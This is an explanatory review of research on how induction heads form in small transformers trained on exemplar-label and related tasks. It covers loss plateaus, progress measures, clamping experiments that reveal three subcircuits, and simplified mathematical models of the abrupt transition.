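The exemplars come from a Gaussian mixture, with each class scattered around a random center. A sequence usually has 17 tokens, made up of eight exemplar-label pairs and the query, and there are 32 possible labels. Each token's vector has 65 numbers for position and 63 for content. The sequence starts at a random point among the 65 positions, which encourages the network to learn rules about relative position, such as "look one place back". The classifier after the two attention layers has three layers, because with fewer it could not memorize every class perfectly.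 Reddy ran each experiment with six random seeds, so the starting weights and the data differed between runs. To focus on copying, Reddy also mixed in training sequences with new classes and randomly assigned labels, which memorization cannot solve. In one example run, these sequences made up 80 percent of the data.

### A slow rise and a sudden jump

On test sequences with new classes, accuracy rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 100 percent. Reddy explains the slow phase as the network guessing among the labels in the context. An untrained network picks the right label about one time in 32, or 3 percent. Once it has learned that the answer is always one of the eight labels in the context, but not which one, it is right one time in eight, or 12.5 percent. If it divides its probability evenly among those eight labels, its loss falls from ln 32 ≈ 3.47 to ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The rest of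 the loss disappears when accuracy jumps.

This kind of guessing does not require a working circuit. Before the jump, the first layer in Reddy's network spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, and the second layer showed no clear pattern. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the last position an average of all 17 tokens, which contains a trace of each of the eight labels. The classifier only has to learn to recognize these traces. After the jump, both layers showed the attention patterns of an induction circuit.

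Singh and colleagues saw the same thing in their smaller task, which has five possible labels, two of which appear in the context. Their network plateaued at 50 percent accuracy and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while random guessing among all five labels would give 20 percent accuracy. It put about equal probability on the two labels in the context, which is consistent with this loss. If it had instead picked one of the two at random and given it 99 percent probability, its accuracy would have been the same, but its average loss would have been about 2.3.

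Early in training, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output raised the loss, so the first layer was contributing directly to the prediction. By the end, when the second layer did the copying, the same cut lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. This fits the guessing account, because a single attention layer can identify which labels are present but cannot match them to exemplars.

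The loss on the Markov-chain task of Gibson and colleagues has a similar plateau. They compared the network's predictions with those of several ideal predictors. On the plateau, the network matched a predictor that counts how often each of the ten states has occurred in the sequence and ignores the current state. After the loss dropped, it matched a predictor that counts only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, which is what an induction head computes. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) generalizes this to sequences in which the next token depends on several earlier ones. There, the loss plateaus at the levels of simpler predictors that use fewer of those tokens. The paper proves that these solutions are nearly stationary points, where the gradient shrinks toward zero as the weights and the sequence length grow. Gradient descent takes steps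 proportional to the gradient, so it leaves such points very slowly.

### Four progress measures

Reddy tested the guessing account with four progress measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences. In the measures' names, "item" means an exemplar and "target" means the query.

| Measure | Quantity | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | Probability that the network predicts one of the labels in the context | Slow phase |
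| Target-labels association | Total attention from the query to all the labels in the context, second layer | Slow phase |
| Item-label association | Attention from a token to the one before it, first layer | At the jump |
| Target-item-label association | Attention from the query to the correct label, second layer | At the jump |

The two second-layer measures distinguish attention to labels in general from attention to the correct label. If the query attended equally to all 17 tokens, the eight labels would together receive 8/17 of its attention, or 0.47, and the correct label would receive 0.06. If it attended equally to the eight labels and to nothing else, the labels' total would be 1 and the correct label would receive 0.125. Attention to the correct label much above 0.125 therefore requires matching the query to an item in the context.

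Reddy aligned the six runs at the point where each passed 50 percent accuracy, and their curves nearly coincided. Aligning them hides differences in how long each run took, so the runs agree only in the order of events and the shape of the jump.

The measures can't establish that each step in this order causes the next, with the network first learning to guess, then attending to labels, and then forming the circuit. Singh and colleagues point out that a progress measure only tracks a quantity during ordinary training, so that quantity may or may not influence how the rest of the network learns. This is true even if computing the measure involves an intervention, such as switching off a head in each saved copy of the network.

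The problem appears in a small model that has to learn three vectors, a, b and c, whose product must match a target. Researchers tracked a by its angle to the correct value, and by the loss the model would have at each moment if b and c were already correct. Both measures jumped, as if a were hard to learn, but the loss fell smoothly when the researchers held b and c at their correct values from the start, a technique they call clamping. The gradient for a depends on the sizes of b and c, so the delay in learning a came from the other two vectors. Similarly, the first-layer and second-layer attention measures in Reddy's network could jump together because each depends on the other, or because both depend on something that nobody measured.

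How abrupt a change looks also depends on which quantity is measured. By Reddy's formula for attention, with eight pairs in the context, raising the match score from 0 to 1 increases attention on the correct label by about 0.09, while raising it from 2 to 3 increases it by 0.24. A score that grows steadily therefore produces an attention curve that starts slowly and then steepens. Progress measures are still useful because researchers can compute them from saved copies of the network alone and can use them to choose which experiments to run.

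### Which early changes the jump needs

Either of the two early changes might set off the jump: the classifier's ability to pick out labels from the context, or the second layer's extra attention to labels. To separate them, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a model with three adjustable parameters. The first sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it in the first layer. The second sets how strongly the query attends to tokens whose buffer matches its content. The third makes the query favor labels over exemplars regardless of content, which is possible because labels always stand an odd number of places before the query. Reddy kept the three-layer classifier and the training procedure the same.

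All four progress measures behaved much as they had in the full network, except that the jump came sooner, after a shorter slow phase. Reddy then fixed the third parameter at zero, so the query could no longer favor labels as a group. The other two attention measures still rose and jumped as before. The extra attention to labels is therefore unnecessary in this model, even though it appears first in the full network.

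The reduced model, with its two remaining parameters, also reproduced the effects of the training data that Chan and colleagues had found, such as the effect of the number of classes. Reddy takes this as strong evidence that the formation of the induction head drives the jump in the full network. The result shows that the two attention strengths and a classifier are enough to produce a jump. It is weaker evidence about what is difficult for a full network to learn, because the buffer, the comparison with the query and the copying to the classifier are built into the reduced model. A full network has to learn them, and the reduced model can't be used to determine how much of the plateau is due to that learning.

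### Removing the chance to guess

The other early change, learning to pick out the labels in the context, remained a candidate. Reddy removed it by using eight possible labels instead of 32 and putting eight pairs with different labels in every sequence. The context then always contains every label exactly once, so guessing among the labels in the context is no better than guessing at random from all possible labels.

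Only two of the six runs, which appear to use the reduced model, found the copying solution. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse one. Reddy later checked the full network, which learned to copy reliably when there were more possible labels than pairs but not when the numbers were equal. Six runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the direction of the result is surprising because choosing among eight labels should be easier than choosing among 32. Reddy suggests that the classifier learns to recognize label vectors through guessing. After that, any small shift of attention toward the correct label improves the prediction, so training strengthens the match.

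*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, by Nguyen and Reddy, suggests what may go wrong without this early help. Their sequences have 100 exemplars and only two labels, so both labels are always present. If the labels are random, one usually outnumbers the other. The query is a copy of one of the exemplars, so with 55 labels of one kind and 45 of the other, the more common label is right 55 percent of the time. The network learns from this slight advantage to pass labels from the context to the output with the correct sign. If every sequence has exactly 50 of each label, the advantage is gone, and their theory predicts that tiny differences in the starting weights decide whether training leads to copying or to a poor solution, in which attention avoids the query's matching exemplar and the network reverses the labels it reads. The poor solution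 does slightly better than chance because the other 99 exemplars include 49 with the right label and 50 with the wrong one.

These results make it plausible that a network has to learn to use labels before it learns where to find the right one. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested this order by training the two parts of a small network in separate steps. One of their tasks was to predict the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They fixed the first attention layer so that each position attended to the one before it, leaving only the second layer's attention and the output weights to train. The table gives test accuracy with an alphabet of 50 symbols, averaged over 50 seeds.

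| Training order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both parts together | 100% |
| Attention only | 2% |
| Output only | 16% |
| One attention step, then output | 26% |
| One output step, then one attention step | 100% |

The last network still had a high loss because it assigned little probability to the right answers, and a further round of output training fixed that. When both parts trained together, the output weights also moved first, while attention hardly changed. Han and Ghoshdastidar explain that the gradient for attention depends on how well the output weights distinguish tokens. If those weights treat all tokens alike, moving attention between tokens cannot change the prediction. The training order mattered less when a network with four heads had to detect two symbols, perhaps because the random starting weights already gave some heads a useful signal. The order may therefore matter most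 in narrow networks such as Reddy's, which has one head per layer.

Other evidence suggests that the network does not need a separate guessing strategy. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) removed all but three parameters from a simplified network, and the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before. But one of the three controls how strongly the retrieved label reaches the output, so early learning on the output side could still have contributed. Reddy also notes that many language models may not need the slow phase. Weight tying, a common technique, uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the output side may be able to recognize labels from the start.

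Gibson and colleagues found another regularity in their Markov chains that helps the circuit start forming. Averaged over many chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state is slightly useful to the first layer before the rest of the circuit exists. When they removed this regularity by randomly replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. They had predicted this for a quantity that depends on the other half of the circuit to start growing. The result goes beyond a progress measure because they tested a suspected cause by changing it.

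### Plateaus in other tasks

Networks can guess among labels in the context only when the task provides them, but plateaus also occur in many other tasks. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained transformers with one or two layers on seven simple tasks. Their main example is a moving sum, where the network copies the first number and then adds each neighboring pair, so that 3, 5, 9 becomes 3, 8, 14. (Sums wrap around at 17.) The networks often had a partial solution during the plateau. In the moving sum, the network got the first number right and the others mostly wrong. When adding two numbers with up to four digits, it learned the final carry.

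The closest parallel to guessing among labels comes from a network trained to rearrange 16 numbers according to a permutation given in the input. During the plateau, it produced the right numbers in the wrong order. Like Reddy's networks and those of Singh and colleagues, it learned which tokens belong in the answer before it learned how to choose among them.

Copying a sequence in its original order produced only a very brief plateau. In that task, the source of each output token is always the same distance away, while in the exemplar-label task the distance depends on which exemplar matches the query. The comparison suggests that finding the right token takes longer to learn than copying it, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

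Gopalani and Hu describe two further features of plateaus. First, networks tended to output the same token repeatedly. In the moving sum, about 80 percent of neighboring output tokens were identical after only 50 training steps. Second, the internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Both features are hard to look for in the exemplar-label task because the network predicts only one token per sequence. Early in the training of the Pythia and OLMo-2 language models, the vectors also became nearly parallel, and many of the Pythia models' outputs were a single repeated token. These checks don't show a link between the repetition and few-shot learning.

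Their measure of attention also behaved differently from Reddy's. The share of attention on the relevant positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came while the loss was almost flat. This may be because they used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so small changes in the scores show up directly in the attention weights. They had removed the softmax because other researchers suspected that it caused sudden learning. The loss still plateaued without it, but the plateau was longer when they put the softmax back.

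Networks also make progress that doesn't show in the loss on other tasks. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) examined information that networks had begun to represent while the loss was flat, such as the carry in an addition problem. Erasing this information generally raised the loss more than erasing a random feature did. This shows that the networks use the information, but not that learning it caused the later drop in loss.

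Gopalani and Hu intervened during training and found that attention was the bottleneck. The network learned faster and repeated itself less when they multiplied attention to the correct positions by ten from the start, and the plateau lasted longer when they reduced that attention to a half or a fifth of its normal value. They also gave new networks some of the weights from a trained one. The plateau nearly disappeared when they copied the embeddings and attention weights, but it remained when they copied the feed-forward weights or the embeddings and output layer.

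This is compatible with the finding that the output side has to learn first. An informative output gives attention a direction in which to improve, but attention can still take a long time to learn. In the moving-sum task, most of the plateau remained even with a perfect feed-forward layer. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention is slow to learn.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, extended the idea to language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits, which an induction circuit can do. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task by the end of training, but some smaller ones never did, and models of the same size learned it at very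 different times. For each model that succeeded, the researchers took the first saved version that gave the right answer and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous saved version. This was enough for the earlier version to do the task. The heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. Both had previously spread their attention nearly evenly.

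The experiment shows that attention patterns were the main thing these models lacked just before they succeeded. However, Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which favors a large effect. The experiment also cannot show what had delayed the pattern, because copying a finished pattern into an earlier version of the model skips the training that produced it.

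## Interventions during training and the three subcircuits they reveal

Researchers have to intervene during training to find out why an attention pattern takes so long to form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the copying circuit from the first training step and watched how quickly the rest of the network learned. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen nerve cells.

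The experiments used the five-token task described earlier, with new labels for every sequence. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and worked with vectors of 64 numbers. A separate image network, pretrained on photographs and frozen, turned each character into a vector. The 50 characters form 1,225 pairs, and training used eight of the ten possible pairs of labels. Each combination of a character pair and a label pair allows eight sequences, because the characters can come in either order, the labels can be assigned either way, and the query can be either character. This makes 78,400 training sequences in total. A run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

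Two tests each examined one half of the mechanism. Sequences built from 100 new characters tested whether the network could match exemplars it had never seen. Sequences with the two remaining pairs of labels tested whether it could copy labels from training in new combinations. The network reached 99.99 percent accuracy on its training task and did well on both tests, so it had not simply memorized the sequences.

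### Eight heads where one would do

Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention from the query to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads developed some induction strength. Head 3 formed first and ended up strongest.

They then switched off one head at a time in the trained network. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any of the other seven heads hardly changed it. These small drops understate what some heads can do alone, as they found by switching off every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone was right about 98 percent of the time, Head 2 alone 75 percent and Head 5 alone 65 percent, where guessing between the two labels in the context would give 50.

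Both results make sense if the heads' contributions to the label scores add up. Every head adds its output to the same final vector, and the network predicts the label with the highest total score. Suppose the correct label scores 9 higher than the wrong one, with 5 of that coming from Head 3 and 4 from the other heads. Without Head 3, the correct label still leads by 4, and its probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.98. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads back on in order of strength, the loss fell with each one. It also fell steadily when they left Head 3 off throughout.

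They warn that removing single heads can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that perform the task. The same problem occurs in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three main heads that copy a name to the output and eight backup heads. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup outranked another randomly chosen head only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. When they ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure was 94 percent. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads in each of several language models, which removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the models' improvement on repeated random tokens.

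The first layer of the toy network also had redundant heads. Heads 1, 2 and 5 all attended to the previous token, but removing them one at a time made only Head 2 look important. Singh and colleagues therefore left on just one head in each layer and tried every combination. First-layer Head 2 could support three induction heads, Head 5 could support two, and Head 1 could support one. The strongest induction head worked with any of the three. It worked best with Head 2, and the pair reached 90 percent accuracy when the researchers kept the second layer's value vectors intact.

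The first layer can help the second by influencing where the second-layer heads attend or by influencing the value vectors they copy. To separate these two effects, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they removed groups of first-layer heads while keeping either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors as they were in the intact network. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

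| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns kept | Value vectors kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mattered almost entirely for attention, as the standard account of the circuit implies. The other five first-layer heads were essential for copying in this network, although they aren't needed in the standard account, where an induction head can read the label from the label token's own content. Oddly, removing all eight first-layer heads while keeping the attention patterns gave 55 percent accuracy, better than removing only these five. The previous-token heads apparently interfere with copying when the other heads are absent.

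### Why the extra heads form

One head is nearly enough to perform the task, so Singh and colleagues tested whether the others are needed to learn it. They trained new networks from the same starting weights, each with a single second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but the loss dropped later than in the full network. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. Most of the speedup seems to come from adding one more head, because networks with Head 3 and any one other head learned nearly as fast as the full network.

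Head 3 also learned fastest when trained alone, which suggests that the heads compete and the quickest becomes the strongest. But Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was one of the slowest when trained alone. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned faster tended to become stronger, but the correlation was loose.

One possible explanation is that later heads correct the mistakes Head 3 leaves behind, but the evidence is mixed. Head 3 alone failed on 1,553 of the training sequences. If the other heads had specialized in these, they should have done better on them than on the rest, but they tended to do worse. Head 5, for example, was right on 56 percent of them, compared with 65 percent overall. On the other hand, when the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only copying errors remained, Head 3 made a disproportionate share of its mistakes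 on two of the five labels, where Heads 1 and 5 made almost none. Singh and colleagues leave the question open.

The heads have the same design, so differences in their learning speed must come largely from their random starting weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of competition in a simplified transformer that could solve a task with several induction circuits. The starting weights determined which circuit won, with sharp boundaries between the starting values that favored different circuits.

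### A product of three numbers

The clamping experiments rest on the small model described earlier, in which three vectors have to multiply to a target. The same behavior appears if each vector is a single number and the target is 1:

L = (1 − abc)² / 2

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss. For a, the rate of change is

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

and the rates for b and c have the same form. Time t here is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps. If all three numbers start at 0.01, then bc is 0.0001, so a hardly moves, and b and c are held back in the same way. None of the numbers is difficult to learn. Each one is slow because the other two are small.

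As long as the numbers are small and equal, each grows at a rate equal to its own square, which gives

a = b = c ≈ 1 / (100 − t)

At t = 50, each number has only doubled to 0.02, and their product is 0.000008. At t = 90, each is about 0.1 and the product is still only 0.001. The product then shoots to 1 around t = 100.

If the experimenter clamps c at 1, a and b each grow at a rate equal to their own size while they are small, so both follow 0.01 × e^t and approach 1 at about t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The slow start remains but is much shorter. If the experimenter clamps both b and c at 1, a grows at a rate of 1 − a. This rate is highest at the beginning, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau.

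| Still learning | Product reaches 0.1 | Product reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a only | t = 0.1 | t = 2.3 |
| a and b | t = 3.5 | t = 5.7 |
| a, b and c | t = 98 | t = 100 |

The starting point is close to a saddle point, where every gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Moving a, b and c from 0 to a small value ε lowers the loss by only about ε³, which is one millionth at ε = 0.01. With c clamped at 1, moving a and b to ε lowers it by about ε², or one ten-thousandth. Singh and colleagues proved that their vector model also has a saddle point at zero, and they note that each additional factor should make it harder to escape.

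A smaller starting value makes the difference larger. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the wait from about 100 to 1,000 with three numbers, but only from 4.6 to 6.9 with two. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proved the same pattern for a class of deep networks without attention. If one layer starts at a small scale ε, the length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε. With two such layers it grows as log(1/ε), and with three as 1/ε, however many other layers the network has. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already derived long plateaus and rapid transitions for deep networks whose layers only multiply and add.

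Following the model, researchers can try to separate a real circuit into its subcircuits by clamping some parts and looking at the loss curve while the rest learn. If a plateau remains, the unclamped parts probably still include some that depend on each other to learn. If the loss falls smoothly from the start, they probably don't. A smooth curve isn't proof, because if b started at 0.9 and c were clamped at 1, the loss would fall almost smoothly although both a and b were still learning.

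### Finding the three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues clamped activations, the values that the network computes for each sequence, rather than weights. They had first tried inserting first-layer weights from a trained network, but the result depended on where the weights came from. The second layer learned much faster with a first layer trained from the same random starting weights than with an equally good one trained from different starting weights. A first layer can write its information into any of many subspaces of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read it.

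They split the third of the induction circuit's five operations in two because the query and key vectors are used for matching, while the value vector is used for copying. The last column shows how they grouped the operations.

| Step | Operation | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first-layer head attends to the previous token | First layer |
| 2 | The head copies that token's content forward | First layer |
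| 3a | A second-layer head reads its query and key vectors from the right subspaces | Matching |
| 3b | The second-layer head reads its value vector from the right subspace | Copying |
| 4 | The second-layer head matches the query with the right key | Matching |
| 5 | The second-layer head copies the label to the output | Copying |

To keep the circuit as small as possible, the experiments used networks in which Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer. The next table shows how the loss changed when different parts of the circuit were supplied from the start of training.

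| Parts supplied | Steps left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | 2, 3a, 3b, 4, 5 | Almost the same |
| Whole first layer | 3a, 3b, 4, 5 | A much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | 3b, 5 | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | 1, 2, 3a, 4 | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
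| First layer and copying | 3a, 4 | Closer to exponential |

The second row is surprising because researchers often use attention to the previous token as a sign that the circuit is forming. Giving the network this attention pattern, so that it didn't have to learn it, barely sped up learning. Clamping other sets of first-layer heads gave the same result, except that forcing all eight heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, presumably because some of them would otherwise have helped with copying.

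Supplying the whole first layer made a difference, but a sudden drop remained, so the second layer must contain parts that depend on each other. The remaining rows show that these parts are matching and copying. The plateau disappeared when the network had only copying to learn, and the curve became nearly smooth when it had only matching to learn. Supplying the copying step alone shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 50,000, although researchers had mostly focused on how the network finds the right label and assumed that copying it was easy. The shorter drop fits evidence from other small networks that attention improves only once the output side can use what attention delivers. The count of three subcircuits also agrees with Muşat and colleagues' reduced network, where three parameters were enough for an induction head to form.

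The evidence for the first-layer subcircuit is weaker than for the other two. None of the clamps leaves the first layer to learn by itself, so nobody has shown that its two steps form a single, smoothly learned unit. The clamp that supplies those steps also makes the task easier. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the researchers fed the second layer "A A 0 B A", which is what perfect previous-token heads would deliver, and recorded where it attended. They then fed it the original sequence and imposed the recorded attention. In an ordinary network, the label and the preceding exemplar share one vector, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp delivers them separately, which may explain some of the gain. A sudden drop remained even in this easier version, which strengthens the case that matching and copying delay each other's learning.

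As in the small model, a progress measure would not have shown the distinction. Singh and colleagues gave the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary training run and recorded the loss, which shows how well the network had learned to copy labels by then. This loss dropped suddenly, even though the clamped network learned copying smoothly. The measure did show that copying was learned earlier than the other parts.

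The researchers also clamped a head's attention at intermediate levels, with the other heads switched on. An induction strength of 0.4, for example, means the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the correct label and 0.3 on the wrong one. As they lowered the strength from 1 toward 0, the smooth fall in loss slowed and then turned back into a plateau followed by a sudden drop. At −1, where the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. Networks sometimes found this solution without the intervention when there were only two possible labels. With more labels, imperfect versions of it generalized poorly to new label pairs, which may be why networks didn't find it on their own.

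The main results on the subcircuits held for all five sets of starting weights that Singh and colleagues tried. These results also help describe what happens when networks later switch from copying to a memory-based strategy. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), reports that the two strategies share two of the three subcircuits. This matches the earlier finding that the second layer hardly changes during the switch.

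### Why more classes and more labels delay the drop

Increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels delayed the drop in loss. Singh and colleagues used clamping to find which part of the circuit was responsible.

When the experimenters supplied the first layer and copying, the network had only matching left to learn, and it learned more slowly with more characters, possibly because distinguishing more characters requires more precise matching. When they supplied the first layer and matching, leaving only copying to learn, more labels slowed learning considerably, but more characters did not. When they supplied only the first layer, both changes slowed learning. They could not have separated the two effects if they had treated the induction head as a single unit.

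They also found that extra labels did not slow matching, but this follows from how the clamps work. When the clamps supply the first layer, the head's scores for the two label positions depend only on exemplars. When they also supply copying, these scores become the output scores for the two labels in the context, and every other label is ruled out, so the number of possible labels cannot affect the loss. The result for copying is more informative because the network still had to produce the right label from the full set.

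The larger number of training sequences can't explain the delay in copying either. Going from 50 to 100 characters raises that number from 78,400 to 316,800, and going from five to ten labels raises it to 352,800. The increases are similar, but only additional labels made copying harder to learn. This delay was less regular in the complete network. With some starting weights, the network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with ten.

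More classes only made matching harder here, because the labels changed with every sequence and there was no competing memorizing strategy to weaken. In the earlier experiments, more classes promoted in-context learning by making memorizing harder. The effect of extra labels may also depend on how many there already are. Reddy's network needed more possible labels than there were pairs in the context to learn copying reliably. Singh and colleagues' standard task already met that condition, with five possible labels and two pairs, and adding more labels made copying slower to learn.

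Singh and colleagues suggest that this might matter when choosing a language model's vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary represents text with fewer tokens, so more text fits into the context, but it might make copying harder and so delay the formation of induction heads. They did not test this on a language model.

### Short sequences and ideal parts

Every sequence in these experiments had five tokens, with the labels always one and three places before the query. A head could learn to favor these two positions and never have to search a long context. Muşat and colleagues found that the time an induction head takes to form in their simplified network grows with the square of the context length. Singh and colleagues did not vary the length, and matching may account for more of the delay when there are many exemplars.

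Studying Head 3 alone made the curves easier to read, but the ordinary network trains eight second-layer heads together, and adding even one head sped up learning. The three subcircuits describe one path through the network. They do not explain how several paths speed each other up, or why five first-layer heads come to contribute to copying when a simpler route exists. The network was also very small and had no feed-forward layers, which could perform part of this computation in a language model.

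The experimenters chose the clamped values based on the circuit they expected to find. A clamp therefore shows how fast a network learns when it receives an ideal part, which ordinary training may never produce. The trained heads fell short of ideal, and most made many copying errors even with perfect attention.

Clamping is practical in the toy task partly because each sequence has one correct label in a known position. It takes about three times as much computation per training step as a progress measure, but clamped networks need fewer steps, so total computation can be lower. In ordinary text, many tokens have no earlier match to copy from, and for many others several parts of the context could help. To clamp matching in a language model, an experimenter would first have to decide where its heads should attend.

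## Mathematical models of the abrupt transition

Clamping showed that parts of the induction circuit delay each other's learning. Singh and colleagues used a product of three numbers as a guide, but it was only an analogy and left out attention, labels and context length. Other researchers have written equations for the circuit itself and worked out how training changes it. They used these models to explain why the loss drops suddenly, describe the order in which the parts form, and estimate how much a longer context delays them. All of these models rely on simplifications that don't hold in ordinary training.

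### Reddy's loss

Reddy wrote the loss on the exemplar-label task as a function of three adjustable numbers. The second layer passes the classifier a weighted mixture of the labels in the context. With N exemplar-label pairs and an attention score of y for the correct label, the attention formula from the first section gives the correct label a weight of e^y / (e^y + 2N) and each of the other labels a weight of 1 / (e^y + 2N).

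The classifier has one vector for each of the L possible labels and scores a label by the dot product of its vector with the mixture. If all labels behave alike, the classifier depends on a single number r, the amount by which a classifier vector's dot product with its own label exceeds its dot product with any other label. At r = 0, the classifier gives every label the same score, regardless of the attention layers' output.

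The correct label has to beat the N − 1 wrong labels in the context, which are also in the mixture, and the L − N labels that don't appear in the context at all. Its lead over a wrong label in the context is z, and its lead over an absent label is z′:

z = r × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = r × e^y / (e^y + 2N)

Softmax turns these leads into a probability for the correct label. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

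loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

The attention score y depends on both attention layers:

y = m × e^p / (e^p + N)

Here p is the extra score that a label gives to the token before it in the first layer, and m is the strength of the match in the second layer. The fraction is the share of the label's first-layer attention that goes to its exemplar. The rest of the attention from the label in pair k is spread over 2k − 1 other tokens, a number that averages N over all the pairs. A score that goes into a softmax is called a logit, and Reddy describes the three parameters as nested logits because p helps determine y, which helps determine the final scores.

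### The cliff

With Reddy's usual 32 labels and eight pairs, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 + 7 + 24 = 32 when all three parameters are zero, so the loss is log 32 ≈ 3.47. If r grows while attention stays even, z remains zero but z′ increases. The terms for the 24 absent labels then shrink toward zero, so the sum approaches 8 and the loss approaches the guessing plateau at log 8 ≈ 2.08.

At the starting point, only r has a gradient. Its size is

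(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1)) = 24 / (32 × 17) ≈ 0.044

Changing m alters the mixture, but this has no effect while the classifier ignores the mixture. Changing p has no effect while m is zero. So r has to grow before m can start, and m has to grow before p can.

The next table shows how much the loss falls when the attention score y goes from 0 to 1.

| Readout r | Loss at y = 0 | Loss at y = 1 | Fall |
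|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.42 | 3.34 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 2.24 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 2.23 | 0.08 | 2.14 |

The same small shift in attention has about 25 times as much effect with a strong readout as with a weak one. Reddy calls the steep part of this surface a cliff. The slow rise in r moves the network toward the edge, and then m and p grow quickly because each increases the other's gradient.

The equations reproduce the cliff better than the plateau. If all three parameters start at zero and follow their gradients at the same rate, the loss takes about 90 units of training time to fall from 3.47 to 3.2, and less than 15 more to fall below 1. The steep fall begins when r is only 4 or 5, so the loss never settles at 2.08, whereas the network of Singh and colleagues did settle at its guessing level. A real network probably stays there longer because it also has to learn steps that are built into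 Reddy's equations, such as where to store the exemplar and where to look for it.

When L = N, no labels are absent and the last term of the loss disappears. The gradient for r at the starting point is then also zero, which makes the starting point a saddle. Close to it, the loss depends on the product of r and m, so it falls if both become positive or both become negative. The negative case resembles the poor solution that Nguyen and Reddy predicted for their two-label task, in which the network reverses the labels it reads. These two directions of descent are consistent with the mixed results that Reddy got with equal numbers of labels and pairs.

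Reddy presents this loss as a phenomenological model, one designed to reproduce the behavior rather than derived from a network's weights. The model leaves out the exemplars' contribution to the mixture, the randomness of training batches and the limited length of the vectors.

### From thousands of weights to three

Muşat and colleagues started from a simplified but complete transformer and derived most of the reduction. Each exemplar and label is a random vector of length D, with a second vector attached to mark its position. A label's position vector is its exemplar's with the two halves swapped, so a head can learn to connect the label to its exemplar. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding to it, which keeps the two separate. The network has to output the correct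 label's vector, and the loss is the squared distance from that vector.

This network has 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16. The researchers proved that training changes them in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data has no preferred direction.

The argument uses the data's rotational symmetry. Rotating every exemplar and label vector in the same way produces data that is just as likely as the original, so the average gradient must stay the same. But rotating the inputs also rotates the gradient of any block of weights that compares content with content, so that block's average gradient must be a matrix that no rotation changes. The only such matrices are multiples of the identity matrix, which have the same number all along the diagonal and zeros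 elsewhere. The whole block therefore reduces to a single number, which measures how strongly the network uses the plain dot product of two vectors.

Blocks that compare content with position must stay at zero. Reversing the sign of every position vector would leave the data equally likely but reverse the gradient for these blocks, so that gradient must be zero. Blocks that compare positions are described by two numbers, one for matching identical position vectors and one for linking a label's position vector to its exemplar's. In total, the weights are described by three numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and four in the output layer. Weights that start at zero have this form, and each training step preserves it.

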